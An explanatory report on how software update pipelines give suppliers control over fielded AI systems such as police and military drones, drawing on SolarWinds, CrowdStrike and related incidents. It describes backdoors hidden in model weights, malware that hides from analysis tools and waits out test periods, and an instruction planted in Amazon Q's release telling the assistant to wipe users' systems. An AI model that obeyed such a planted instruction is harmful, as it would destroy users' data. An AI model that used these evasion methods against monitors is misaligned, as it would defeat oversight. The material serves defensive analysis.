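# Software Update Pipelines as a Single Point of Control over Fielded AI Systems

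## How updates give control over systems in use

A software update replaces some of the software on a machine already in use. Phones, cars and aircraft receive updates, as do the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that armed forces and police use to pick out people in video, sort documents and fly drones. The update pipeline is the series of steps by which people write, build, sign, distribute and install the changed software. The update authority is the person or body whose approval a machine requires before it accepts a change. One authority often approves updates for thousands of machines, so that the maker can fix a fault in all of them at once. Whoever holds or steals the power to approve updates can also change how all those machines behave, stop them, or leave them without repairs.

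In an invented case, a national police force flies small quadcopters from one maker, and the same country's army flies fixed-wing reconnaissance drones from another. The makers are rivals, but both run their drones on an operating system from a third company, Halden, and send out updates through Halden's service. Halden is an integrator, a firm that combines other firms' models and software into the system the user operates. Many states divide armed power among separate forces so that none can seize the state alone, which political scientists call counterbalancing. The police and the army here are formally separate, but their drones take instructions from the same company.

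Something close to this arrangement exists at Auterion, a drone software company with headquarters in the United States. In *Managing your drone fleet just got a whole lot easier!* (2025), Auterion announced that drone manufacturers could publish their own software releases through its fleet-management service, Auterion Suite. The manual *Auterion Suite*, from the drone manufacturer DeltaQuad, lists over-the-air updates among the service's functions. Rozouvan's *Rheinmetall and Auterion sign agreement on common unmanned operating system* reports that the German arms company Rheinmetall has also agreed to develop a common operating standard with Auterion for military drones in the air, on land and at sea. Rheinmetall wants a common standard because, according to its chief digital officer, there are more than 200 types of aerial drone in Ukraine, which makes training slow and expensive and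 leaves no guarantee that the drones can work together.

### From source code to installation

Suppose Halden wants the drones to recognise people better at dusk. An engineer edits the source code, and colleagues retrain the vision model on new footage. Anyone who can write to the company's code repository could also make an unauthorised change. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way to users, lists the points where tampering is possible and gives an example for each, usually a real attack. Its example for the writing stage is a contractor for the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap who used legitimate access to divert funds. Outsiders can also tamper with code if they break in, as they did at the server holding the source code of the programming language PHP. Halden's engineers also rely on components written by people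 outside the company, each with its own pipeline.

A build server then turns the source code into the file that the drones will install. Its administrators, or an intruder with their access, can add code that reviewers of the source will not see. The attackers who compromised SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, did this. Halden signs the finished file, a step explained below, and uploads it to the servers where its customers download updates.

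Tampering at the download stage is easier to catch. Attackers once used leaked credentials to put a malicious file where customers of the software-testing company Codecov would download it. A drone that checks signatures would reject a file altered after signing. Even with signature checks, the people who run the download servers can send the new version to the police and not to the army. They can also keep offering last year's version, whose signature is still valid, unless the drones can tell that a newer one exists.

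Installation is the last step, and the user may have some control over it. Auterion's *Software Update*, the manual for its drone computer, describes a single file containing the operating system and the flight firmware. The operator can install it through the control app, remotely through the fleet service, or over a USB cable. When the cable is used, the drone restarts, verifies the file and installs it within about five minutes. The app lets the operator install the file immediately or download it for later. A police technician who has that choice can wait a week to see how the update behaves elsewhere, but still cannot see what is in it.

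In the invented case, each drone maker can change only its own fleet, while Halden's engineers, build administrators and signers can change both. Security advice tends to encourage this arrangement. SLSA recommends that organisations "concentrate trust in shared infrastructure", since experts can harden one build platform far more thoroughly than twenty. This reasoning is sound for outsiders looking for the weakest of many build platforms, but it offers much less protection against an insider at the shared platform or a government that can give the platform's owner orders.

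### What a signature proves

Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a file so that a machine can check who approved it and whether it has changed since. The procedure in Encryption Consulting's *Code Signing Best Practices in the SDLC* is the usual one. Halden's signing tool first computes a fingerprint of the file, called a hash: a short number that comes out completely different if even one character of the file changes. The tool then combines the hash with the signing key, a secret number that only Halden holds, and the result is the signature. Every drone carries a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. In symbols, with H for the hash function:

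signature = Sign(secret key, H(file))

The drone computes H(file) for itself and installs the file only if Verify(public key, H(file), signature) succeeds.

According to Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018) in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, a bulletin of the US standards agency NIST, a successful signature check establishes the integrity of the data and the identity of whoever controlled the code when it was signed. It does not establish that the code is any good. Their list of threats includes theft of the secret key and also the "signing of unauthorized or malicious code", in which case the signature is valid and the drone installs the malicious file. They therefore expect the signer to check who is requesting a signature and whether that person is authorized, and they note that some systems need two or more trusted people to approve each request. SLSA has the same limit,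 as it offers no remedy against a malicious producer of closed-source software.

The public key stored in the drone matters as much as the company's secret key, because whoever installs the public key decides who the update authority is. Cooper and colleagues call such a stored key a trust anchor. If the army's drones hold only Halden's public key, a general has the legal authority to order an update and army programmers can write one, but the drones will reject it until Halden signs it.

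Approval is even less of a guarantee of safety when an update contains an AI model, because nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting its file. In NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the cyber security agencies of New Zealand and several partner countries warn that malicious changes to a model can be hard to detect before testing. They add that hashes and signatures can show that a copy of training data matches its source, but not whether someone altered the data before publication. Likewise, a signature on a model would not reveal a change that Halden's own staff, or an intruder among them, made the week before signing.

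### The parts of an AI system that an update can change

The drones run a vision model on board, and a language model at headquarters turns flight records into written summaries. An update can change any of the following parts of this system.

| Part | What it does in the example | What a changed version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that turn a camera image into "person" or "vehicle" | Recognise a new type of vehicle, or carry a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions its maker chose |
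| System prompt | Standing written instructions to the language model | Leave one kind of event out of every summary |
| Safety filters | Separate models or rules that block certain requests and answers | Refuse a task that officers performed yesterday, or permit one that the filters used to block |
| Thresholds | The confidence, say 0.80, above which a drone reports a detection | At 0.95, miss many people whom the model did notice |
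| Surrounding software | Maps, radio links, no-fly areas, the operator's screen | Keep drones out of a district, or copy their video to another address |
| Firmware | Low-level software in the flight controller, radio and camera | Prevent the machine from starting |

A model's weights can fill many gigabytes, while a threshold is a single number and a system prompt is perhaps a page of text, so the changes that are easiest to send are also the easiest to overlook. An organisation that tests new models carefully may approve a new configuration file with little review. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and its partners in four other countries advise organisations to confirm the origin and integrity of every artifact, and to keep models, parameters and configurations under version control so that someone can trace each change and go back to the last good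 version.

### Hosted, on-site and air-gapped models

A provider's control over a model in use depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's or a cloud company's computers, and the customer uses it over a network. The customer installs nothing, so the provider can change the model between one question and the next. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what developers of closed models can do after release: update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down.

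Military customers also accept this kind of vendor control. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI describes a cloud-only deployment for classified work at the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. OpenAI keeps full discretion over the safety software around the model, "including running and updating classifiers", and puts no models on edge devices, the computers on drones and vehicles or carried by soldiers. The company presents its control as a safeguard against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The same access would make it technically possible to block or unblock any other use.

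A model that runs on the customer's own servers is sometimes more independent, but it can still need a connection to the vendor. Google Cloud offers a version of its Gemini model that runs on a single machine in the customer's building. The machine must keep exchanging a "heartbeat" signal over the internet to confirm that nobody has tampered with the software. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines holding the model shut down until it returns. The heartbeat is a security measure, but it also means that a cut cable, enemy jamming or a decision by Google can shut the model down.

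Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are at the other extreme. OpenAI released two in August 2025, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after release the company could not add protections against determined attackers or revoke their access. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that nobody can roll back all copies of an open-weight model or ensure that they all receive safety updates. An army running such a model on its own servers needs no permission to keep using it, but no supplier has a duty to repair the model unless the army pays for that service.

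An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, so somebody has to carry updates in. In the routine that Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes, staff download the software on a connected computer, take it across on a portable drive, and compare its checksum, an unsigned hash. That comparison catches a damaged or swapped file, provided the list of correct checksums came by a route the attacker did not control. The provider cannot change or stop anything remotely, but any backdoor or expiry date already in the file crosses the gap with it. The gap also slows delivery. Microsoft took 18 months to bring OpenAI's GPT-4 to its air-gapped cloud for Top Secret work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

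A drone in the field moves between these conditions. It resembles the connected server while it is linked to Halden's service, then is air-gapped for about an hour once it takes off with its radio silent.

### Three separate powers

Halden's control over updates consists of three powers, which different people could hold.

Altering a system through an update requires the signing key or a way to get a file signed. With either, Halden could raise the detection threshold on the police quadcopters and leave the army's drones unchanged. The quadcopters would fly normally, and the police might take weeks to notice that they were finding fewer people.

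Disabling a system can require much less access than changing its code. Remote disablement means making equipment unusable from a distance by a command, a lock or the withdrawal of a service. An employee who can suspend a customer's account may be able to do this without touching the code. Latent disablement is a built-in condition, such as an expiry date, that stops equipment unless someone renews it, so nobody has to act on the day it stops. Users notice a disabled drone at once, but they may not know whether the cause was a decision, an attack or a mistake. A faulty update can stop machines just as thoroughly as a deliberate act, as happened with an update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024.

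A supplier can withhold maintenance without technical access, simply by doing nothing. Halden could go bankrupt, lose its export licence, or put the army at the back of the queue. SLSA treats this danger separately from tampering, under "availability", meaning the assurance that people can go on building and maintaining a piece of software. Administrative requirements can also block updates. To download Auterion's drone firmware by hand, for instance, an operator needs a valid account with the company and a registered device. If the account lapses, the drones will still fly that day, but they will get steadily worse, and outsiders will struggle to tell a deliberate delay in updates from an ordinary one.

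A supplier that hosts an AI system can alter it, disable it on command, and control its maintenance. An air gap prevents the supplier from disabling the system on command, but the supplier still controls maintenance. It can also still alter the system for as long as the customer keeps bringing in files that the customer cannot inspect.

### Why systems in use need frequent updates

Refusing updates might be a workable way to escape this control for a simple machine with no network connection, but it leaves software that an enemy can reach open to attack. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that figure from the security company Rapid7, while *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days for organisations to repair flaws that attackers are already using. Attacks often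 begin before a repair exists, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that exploitation starts a mean of seven days before the patch is released.

AI is shortening the interval further. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a working attack from little more than a rumour of the flaw, before the public patch was out. In June 2026 the US government cut its own window for fixing flaws to three days (iTnews, *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*). Most of this evidence concerns office networks and internet servers, and a drone kept in a crate is less exposed. But Halden's update service and the tablets that control the drones are ordinary connected computers, so the figures apply to them reasonably well.

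Military systems also need updates because the enemy adapts. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) finds that development cycles in Ukraine have shrunk from years to weeks or even days. A vision model trained on last spring's vehicles will do poorly against this autumn's camouflage, and a radio link may become useless once the enemy learns to jam it.

In a January memorandum on AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026) ordered its AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models in future. The department wants "rapid model updates across all echelons" and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also requires modular designs with open interfaces, so that another firm can replace a component without the main contractor's help. If programme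 managers enforce this requirement, it would reduce the control that a company like Halden has.

Thirty days gives the customer little time to test a new model. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to fully evaluate the accuracy, performance and security of each new version of a model before putting it into use. A customer that receives a new model every few months, with patches in between that cannot wait a week, will have to choose which of them to test fully and which to install after checking only the signature.

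## Attacks through updates: the SolarWinds investigations

In 2020 attackers used a routine software update to get into the networks of US government agencies. The update was for Orion, a product that organisations use to monitor and manage their computer networks. Its maker, the Texas company SolarWinds, signed the file with its own key and offered it on its website, and customers installed it as they would any other update. Orion's update pipeline had the same steps as Halden's, although Orion is neither a weapon nor an AI system. SolarWinds, two security firms and several US agencies have published unusually detailed accounts of how the attackers used the pipeline.

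### How a backdoor got into a signed product

Nobody has established how the attackers first got into SolarWinds. *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, which the company published about five months after the discovery, narrows the possibilities to three: an unknown flaw in another firm's product, guessed passwords, or an employee tricked by, for example, a phishing email. By about January 2019 the intruders had working credentials and were studying the company's systems. In October 2019 they added a test modification to a release of Orion to see whether they could.

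For the real operation, the attackers wrote a tool that investigators call SUNSPOT. The security company CrowdStrike, which helped SolarWinds investigate, analyzed the tool in its report *SUNSPOT*. A timestamp in the tool's file suggests that the attackers compiled it on 20 February 2020. The tool ran on a build server and checked every second whether the server had started to compile Orion. When that happened, it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, waited for the compiler to finish, and put the original back, so a programmer who opened the source file before or after compilation would have seen the correct code.

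The attackers took care not to break the build, since a failure would have sent engineers looking for the cause. Their tool replaced the file only if it was exactly the version they expected, and the inserted code suppressed the compiler warnings it would otherwise have triggered. SolarWinds found that the attackers never changed its source code repository, so even careful review of code changes would not have revealed the backdoor.

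After that the pipeline ran as usual. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain* (2020), the first public analysis of the backdoor, reports that SolarWinds signed one altered component on 24 March 2020 and that further malicious updates with genuine signatures followed until May. FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, named the backdoor SUNBURST.

The signature did not protect customers because SolarWinds signed the file after the backdoor had been inserted. Its signing system computed a hash of the file it received from the build server and signed that hash. Every customer's computer then computed the same hash, so the signature check passed. The attackers did not have to steal the signing key or impersonate anyone who was allowed to request a signature, since the request came from the company's real build process. Threshold signing, in which several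 key holders must approve a file, would only have added more approvals of the same bad file, unless one of the approvers had something independent to compare it with. SolarWinds' chief executive drew a similar lesson in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (Ramakrishna, 2021), telling a Senate committee that code-signing practices had "proven to be inadequate" and promising to add builds from several independent pipelines.

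### Eighteen thousand downloads and about a hundred victims

Once on a customer's server, SUNBURST stayed inactive for a random period of 12 to 14 days. The police technician in the invented case, who waits a week to see how an update behaves elsewhere, would have seen a normal program. The first group in a staged rollout would have too, unless it ran the update for more than two weeks and closely watched its network traffic. Even then, the traffic was hard to spot because the attackers had made it look like Orion's own usage reports, FireEye found. The backdoor also checked for security and analysis tools and stayed inactive while certain ones were running.

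After the wait, the backdoor looked up an internet address that contained the encoded name of the victim's network. The attackers could see from these lookups who had installed the update, and they sent further malicious software only to the organisations that interested them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found such lookups in its records from April to November 2020. They peaked in July, possibly because many customers are slow to install updates.

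In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser for cyber, attributed the attack to an actor "likely of Russian origin". She said that roughly 18,000 organisations had downloaded the malicious update and that the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The attackers therefore compromised well under one per cent of the organisations they could have reached.

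Both numbers may overstate how many organizations the attackers hacked through the update. The larger one is a count of downloads. Some customers never installed the file, and others ran Orion on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not reach its controllers. SolarWinds later estimated from a sample of address lookups that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of its customers through SUNBURST. The company had an obvious interest in a low figure, but it also counted only customers hacked through SUNBURST, while the White House's count was broader. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, by the US cyber security agency CISA, describes Orion as one of the ways the attackers first got into networks, so some of the victims in the White House's count may have been hacked another way.

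The attackers seem to have wanted information, but their access would have let them do more. SUNBURST accepted commands to copy files and run programs, and also to restart the machine or turn off its services. Neuberger told reporters that a compromise this wide was a concern partly because it could become disruptive. An intruder in Halden's build server would have the same options. The police and the army would receive identical files with identical signatures. The intruder could leave the police quadcopters alone for years and activate the backdoor only in the army's drones, so no test on the police fleet would reveal it.

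### How investigators found the backdoor

FireEye discovered the attack while investigating a breach of its own systems. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (Mandia, 2021), the chief executive's testimony to Congress, describes an alert in late November 2020 that someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. Such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye followed up and learned that the employee had not made this one. More than 100 staff then worked on the case. After exhausting nearly every other explanation for the intrusion, they turned to a server running Orion, decompiled the whole product (converted its machine code into a readable form) and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day, almost nine months after SolarWinds signed the altered component. The attackers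 had removed their code from the build environment in June.

Others had seen traces of the attack earlier. The US Justice Department noticed suspicious traffic in late May 2020 but did not understand what it meant, according to a Wired report discussed in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. Unit 42 reports that Palo Alto Networks saw its own Orion server contact the attackers' address on 29 September and blocked a second-stage attack on 5 October. Palo Alto Networks told SolarWinds and concluded that the incident was isolated. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* mentions two customer complaints that the company now thinks may have been related to the attack. SolarWinds had investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security firms, but they did not find the cause.

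At least three organisations with professional security staff had investigated odd behaviour without tracing it to the update. Taking apart a large commercial product is slow, specialised work, and a valid signature from a known supplier gives investigators a reason to look elsewhere first. The Washington Times (2021) reported Senator Mark Warner's complaint that the government's multibillion-dollar cyber security enterprise had not detected the attack. The Justice Department episode suggests that this was partly because investigators did not connect what they had observed.

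By analyzing SUNBURST's code, FireEye found a condition under which the backdoor would shut itself down. It worked with Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy to trigger that condition through the address the backdoor contacted. This disabled copies that could still reach the address, but it did not remove intruders who had already set up other ways into a network.

### Rebuilding and comparing the finished program

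A second build on a clean machine would have exposed SUNSPOT. Software has a reproducible build if anyone who starts from the same source code, with the same compiler and the same outside components, gets exactly the same file, down to the last bit. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, explain how this helps. Several parties build the program separately and publish the hashes of their results. For two builders the expected result is:

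H(build₁(source)) = H(build₂(source))

If the hashes differ, either the build is not reproducible or someone has tampered with it. In the Orion case, a second builder would have taken the clean source from the repository and compiled it on a server without SUNSPOT. The result would have differed from the official release, and someone could have investigated the difference before any customer installed the release. When many builders take part, users can rely on the hash that more than half report, and an attacker would have to take over at least half the builders to mislead anyone.

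Two builds of the same code often differ even when nobody has tampered with them. Compilers record the date or the name of the folder containing the code, and some tools process files in whatever order the disk supplies them. To find such differences, the volunteers behind Debian, a large collection of free software built around Linux, build every package twice under conditions as different as they can make them. They vary more than 30 conditions, including the clock, which is set 18 months ahead for the second build. By 2021, seven years after the effort began, over 95% of the more than 30,000 packages in Debian's development branch built reproducibly.

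Few other projects come close to that. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, tried to rebuild popular packages written in Python, the usual language of AI software. They left out packages with components compiled for a particular type of machine, which are harder to reproduce. Of the remaining 10,449 releases, one automatic tool rebuilt 68.0% and another 56.5%, but only 15.4% of the first tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the second's matched the published files exactly. Most of the mismatches were harmless. A program that disregards harmless differences according to fixed rules raised the share of acceptable matches to 60.2% and 78.9%, respectively, of the rebuilds that started from the same source. Somebody still has to examine the remaining mismatches by hand, and an attacker can hide malicious changes among them. The excluded packages also matter for AI because software that runs models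 on graphics chips usually contains compiled code.

Software containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, have worse figures. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) reports that 2.7% of the buildable container recipes gave identical results unmodified, and 78.7% still differed in content after the researchers corrected for the common causes. Rebuilding also gets harder with age. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), a study of a catalogue of free Android apps, finds that the main obstacle over time is getting an old app to build at all. Armies keep equipment for decades, so an army that wants to check its drone software would have to do so as each update arrives, and store the compiler and components along with the source.

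It would also need the source code. Lamb and Zacchiroli think the method works only where source code is widely available, which rules out most commercial products. Halden could get around this by giving its code to an army laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. SolarWinds chose a weaker arrangement. It now builds its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and compares the results, so an intruder would have to break into all three to avoid detection. But one company runs them all, so the comparison doesn't protect customers if the company's management, or a government with power over it, orders a change.

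*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducible builds bring users no security benefit until independent verifiers rebuild the software and installers warn about or block mismatches. It also says that very few such verifiers exist. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes one, and acknowledges that making the verifiers' own software reproducible remains an open problem.

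Rebuilding would not expose a backdoor that is already in the source. An attacker planted one in XZ Utils, a compression library used across Linux systems, after spending more than two years earning the project's trust with legitimate contributions. Anyone who rebuilt the library from the files the attacker released would have got the same backdoor and a matching hash. A corrupted compiler, which Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture, causes a similar problem because everyone who builds with it gets the same result. In 2015 attackers circulated an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's program for building apps, and thousands of apps containing code it had added reached Apple's store. The Arch Linux study recommends bootstrappable builds as a remedy, in which people construct the compiler step by step from a small starting program that they can inspect.

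The method works poorly for AI models. Rebuilding Halden's vision model would mean repeating its training on the same data in the same order, on hardware where small rounding differences can change the result. An army laboratory could rebuild the drone's ordinary software and compare it bit for bit, but it would have to rely mostly on tests to look for a backdoor in the weights.

### Attacks with other aims

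Unlike the SolarWinds attack, the NotPetya attack of June 2017 was neither selective nor quiet. Unit 42 recounts that the attackers compromised a Ukrainian software company and sent out a destructive program through an update to its accounting software, MeDoc. The program spread by itself from the first infected computers to others on the same networks, and it disrupted organisations around the world. The attackers may have expected the damage to stay mostly in Ukraine, since they chose a Ukrainian accounting product as the way in. A drone maker's customers face a similar risk, because a destructive update meant for one army could reach every other buyer of the same software.

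At the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers targeting the satellite company Viasat got into the network that operators used to manage customers' modems, and used it to disable the modems. They did not need a new version of any product. Neither code signing nor rebuilding addresses this kind of remote disablement.

An attack on Amazon's AI coding assistant, Amazon Q, shows that a malicious update to a product containing a language model can be a text instruction to the model. According to a brief second-hand account in *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?* (Sandelin, 2026), in July 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in the build process to insert an instruction into the official release, telling the assistant to wipe users' systems and delete their cloud resources. The release was available for two days. The product had more than 964,000 installations,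 but like the SolarWinds download figure, this is an upper limit on the number of people at risk. Sandelin reports that only an error in the attacker's text prevented damage. Without that error, the assistant would have carried out the instruction using permissions it already had. A scanner that searches updates for malicious program code could easily miss such an instruction.

Attackers have also reached AI systems through components. Dietrich and White mention Ultralytics, a widely used computer vision package of the kind a drone company might build its vision software on. Intruders hijacked its automated build and added a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.

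The attackers who hijacked updates for the text editor Notepad++ sent malicious files only to selected users, which left very few copies for researchers to find. The SolarWinds attackers had left thousands, because they sent the backdoor to everyone and chose their victims afterwards. Selective delivery also weakens the protection that rebuilding provides, because a verifier who downloads the ordinary version will find nothing wrong with it. To detect the attack, the victim has to compare the hash of the file they received with the hash of the file everyone else received.

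### Compromises that nobody found

Victims notice destructive attacks quickly. NotPetya's victims knew that day that something was wrong, and so did people whose modems stopped working. Espionage and quiet alteration are discovered only if somebody looks, and discovery in the known cases depended heavily on luck. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the XZ Utils backdoor in March 2024 because he noticed, while measuring the speed of a database, that remote logins were taking half a second longer than they should. SUNBURST was discovered after its operators chose to break into a company that investigates break-ins. Mandia testified that the other victim companies had no idea until law enforcement or a business partner told them.

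The public record therefore gives a minimum number of attacks through updates, but not enough information to estimate the total. It probably also overstates the share that were destructive. The uncertainty is greater for weapons, because an army that found a backdoor in its drones would have good reasons not to announce it, so the lack of a well-documented public case of this kind is weak evidence that none has happened.

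The SolarWinds investigations left gaps. In January 2021 the company dated the earliest suspicious activity on its systems to September 2019, but by May it had evidence from around January 2019. It knew that the intruders had moved files that probably contained source code, but it could not determine what was in them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that many of the hackers' techniques were still unknown and that the hackers might have used up to a dozen ways into victims' networks, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News' *SolarWinds, Microsoft, FireEye, CrowdStrike defend actions in major hack* (2021).

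SolarWinds reported that it had not found SUNBURST in any of its more than 70 other products and warned that similar tools might be running inside other software companies. CrowdStrike published the traces that SUNSPOT leaves so those companies could search their build servers for them. A company that finds none of these traces can rule out SUNSPOT, but not a tool written by someone else, which would leave different traces.

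## A faulty update: the CrowdStrike outage and staged rollout

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, the security company that had helped SolarWinds investigate its breach, accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with one of its own updates. CrowdStrike had written and approved the file itself, so a signature check would not have stopped it. The company then published a detailed account of its mistake, which makes the outage unusually good evidence of how fast one supplier can disable machines around the world.

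### The twenty-first input

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. Its sensor, the program installed on each machine, receives two kinds of update. Sensor releases change the program itself, while content files only give it new patterns to look for. Content files go out several times a day, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount in sensor release 7.11, from February 2024. That release could inspect named pipes, channels that Windows programs use to exchange data and that attackers sometimes abuse. A definitions file specified 21 fields for each named-pipe pattern to compare with data from the machine, but the code that collected the data supplied only 20 values.

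The miscount did no harm for almost five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases had wildcards there too, as did the patterns it sent to customers in March and April.

On 19 July the company released two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. A checking program, the Content Validator, compared the file with the definitions, which specified 21 fields, and passed it. On each customer's machine the sensor loaded the file and waited for activity on a named pipe. When activity occurred, the sensor gathered its 20 values, held as a list of 20 memory addresses, and then read a 21st entry past the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read. The number stored there was not a valid address, but the sensor tried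 to read from it. The usual defence is to check the length of the list first, which the sensor did not do.

This part of the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. When kernel code reads invalid memory in this way, Windows stops the whole computer. If a word processor had the same error, Windows would close only the word processor.

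CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the company's reasons for releasing the patterns: a stress test in March, its trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier patterns. None of these involved running the new patterns on a computer. The validator could not make up for the missing test because it relied on the same wrong number as the file it was checking.

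### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Only Windows machines that ran sensor 7.11 or later and were online during those 78 minutes could receive it. It was late evening in Chicago and early afternoon in Sydney, so the file missed American office laptops that were switched off for the night but reached servers that ran all night. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than one per cent of all Windows computers. The damage was disproportionate because many organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike.

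Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. CrowdStrike's kernel driver loads early in the startup process to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. A machine that had stored the bad file therefore loaded it again after the crash and could crash again before downloading the corrected version. Channel Dive describes computers that restarted endlessly or stopped in recovery mode. Microsoft published instructions and scripts for repairing them by hand and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. On 29 July, ten days after the outage, CrowdStrike's count of online Windows sensors was about 99% of its level before the update.

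The most widely quoted loss estimate comes from *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) by Parametrix, a firm that models and insures against outages. Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of it. Health care lost about $1.9 billion and airlines about $860 million, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) reported average losses of $143 million per airline and $6 million per manufacturer.

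Parametrix produced these numbers within a week, and they leave out smaller firms, public bodies and most of the world outside the United States. The airline figure is also hard to reconcile with Delta's later claim. Stempel's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that Delta put its own cost at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, after cancelling 7,000 flights. Either the estimate for the industry was low, Delta's claim is high, or Delta suffered more than half of the industry's losses, which is possible because other airlines recovered faster. Disputes over the bill have continued for two years. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) describes a lawsuit over $5 million that one of United's insurers declined to pay.

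### Careful with the program, careless with the file

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its sensor software in stages, first to its own computers, then to customers who had volunteered as early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to run the latest release (N) or one of the two before it (N-1 and N-2). The AI models that run on the customer's machine were part of the sensor release, so they went through the same stages.

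The content file went through none of them. A customer that stayed two releases behind received the file as soon as an early adopter did, and its machines also crashed if they ran release 7.11 or later. Microsoft's certification of the sensor offered no protection either, because the tests used the content files that existed at the time, and each later file could change what the certified program did without a new test.

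As CrowdStrike stresses, a content file is configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver", but this one made existing code run in a way that nobody had tested. An army would have the same gap in its testing if it tested each new vision model for a month but accepted new detection thresholds on the day they arrived.

Delta's lawsuit alleges that the airline received the update even though it had chosen not to receive automatic updates, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta argues that CrowdStrike therefore entered its computers without permission. CrowdStrike's description of its settings suggests that the choice applied to sensor releases but not to content updates. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue its claim of unauthorized entry and another for gross negligence, without deciding whether either was true. CrowdStrike's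 lawyer expects to win, or at worst to owe a sum in the "single-digit millions of dollars". If that is right, CrowdStrike would bear perhaps a hundredth of the loss Delta claims, and would have less reason to spend money on preventing another outage.

### The arithmetic of a test group

In a staged rollout, the maker sends an update to a small group of machines first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Engineers often call the first group canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

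How large should the group be? Suppose a fault strikes a share p of all machines. One machine picked at random escapes with probability 1 − p, and n machines picked independently all escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, (0.99)³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, so the test group reveals the fault about 95% of the time. Other values of p and n give the following results.

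| Share of machines the fault strikes | 20 test machines | 300 test machines | 3,000 test machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 88% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 26% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of catching a small fault takes about 3/p machines.

CrowdStrike's fault belongs near the top row because a sensor that had loaded the file would crash at the next named-pipe activity. Delta alleges in its complaint that a test on one computer would have exposed the fault, and the arithmetic supports this. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

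When the test group is large, the accidental faults that staged rollout misses are mostly rare ones, which tend to do less damage because they stop few machines. A fault that strikes 0.01% of 8.5 million machines stops 850 of them. The damage can still be serious if those machines are important ones.

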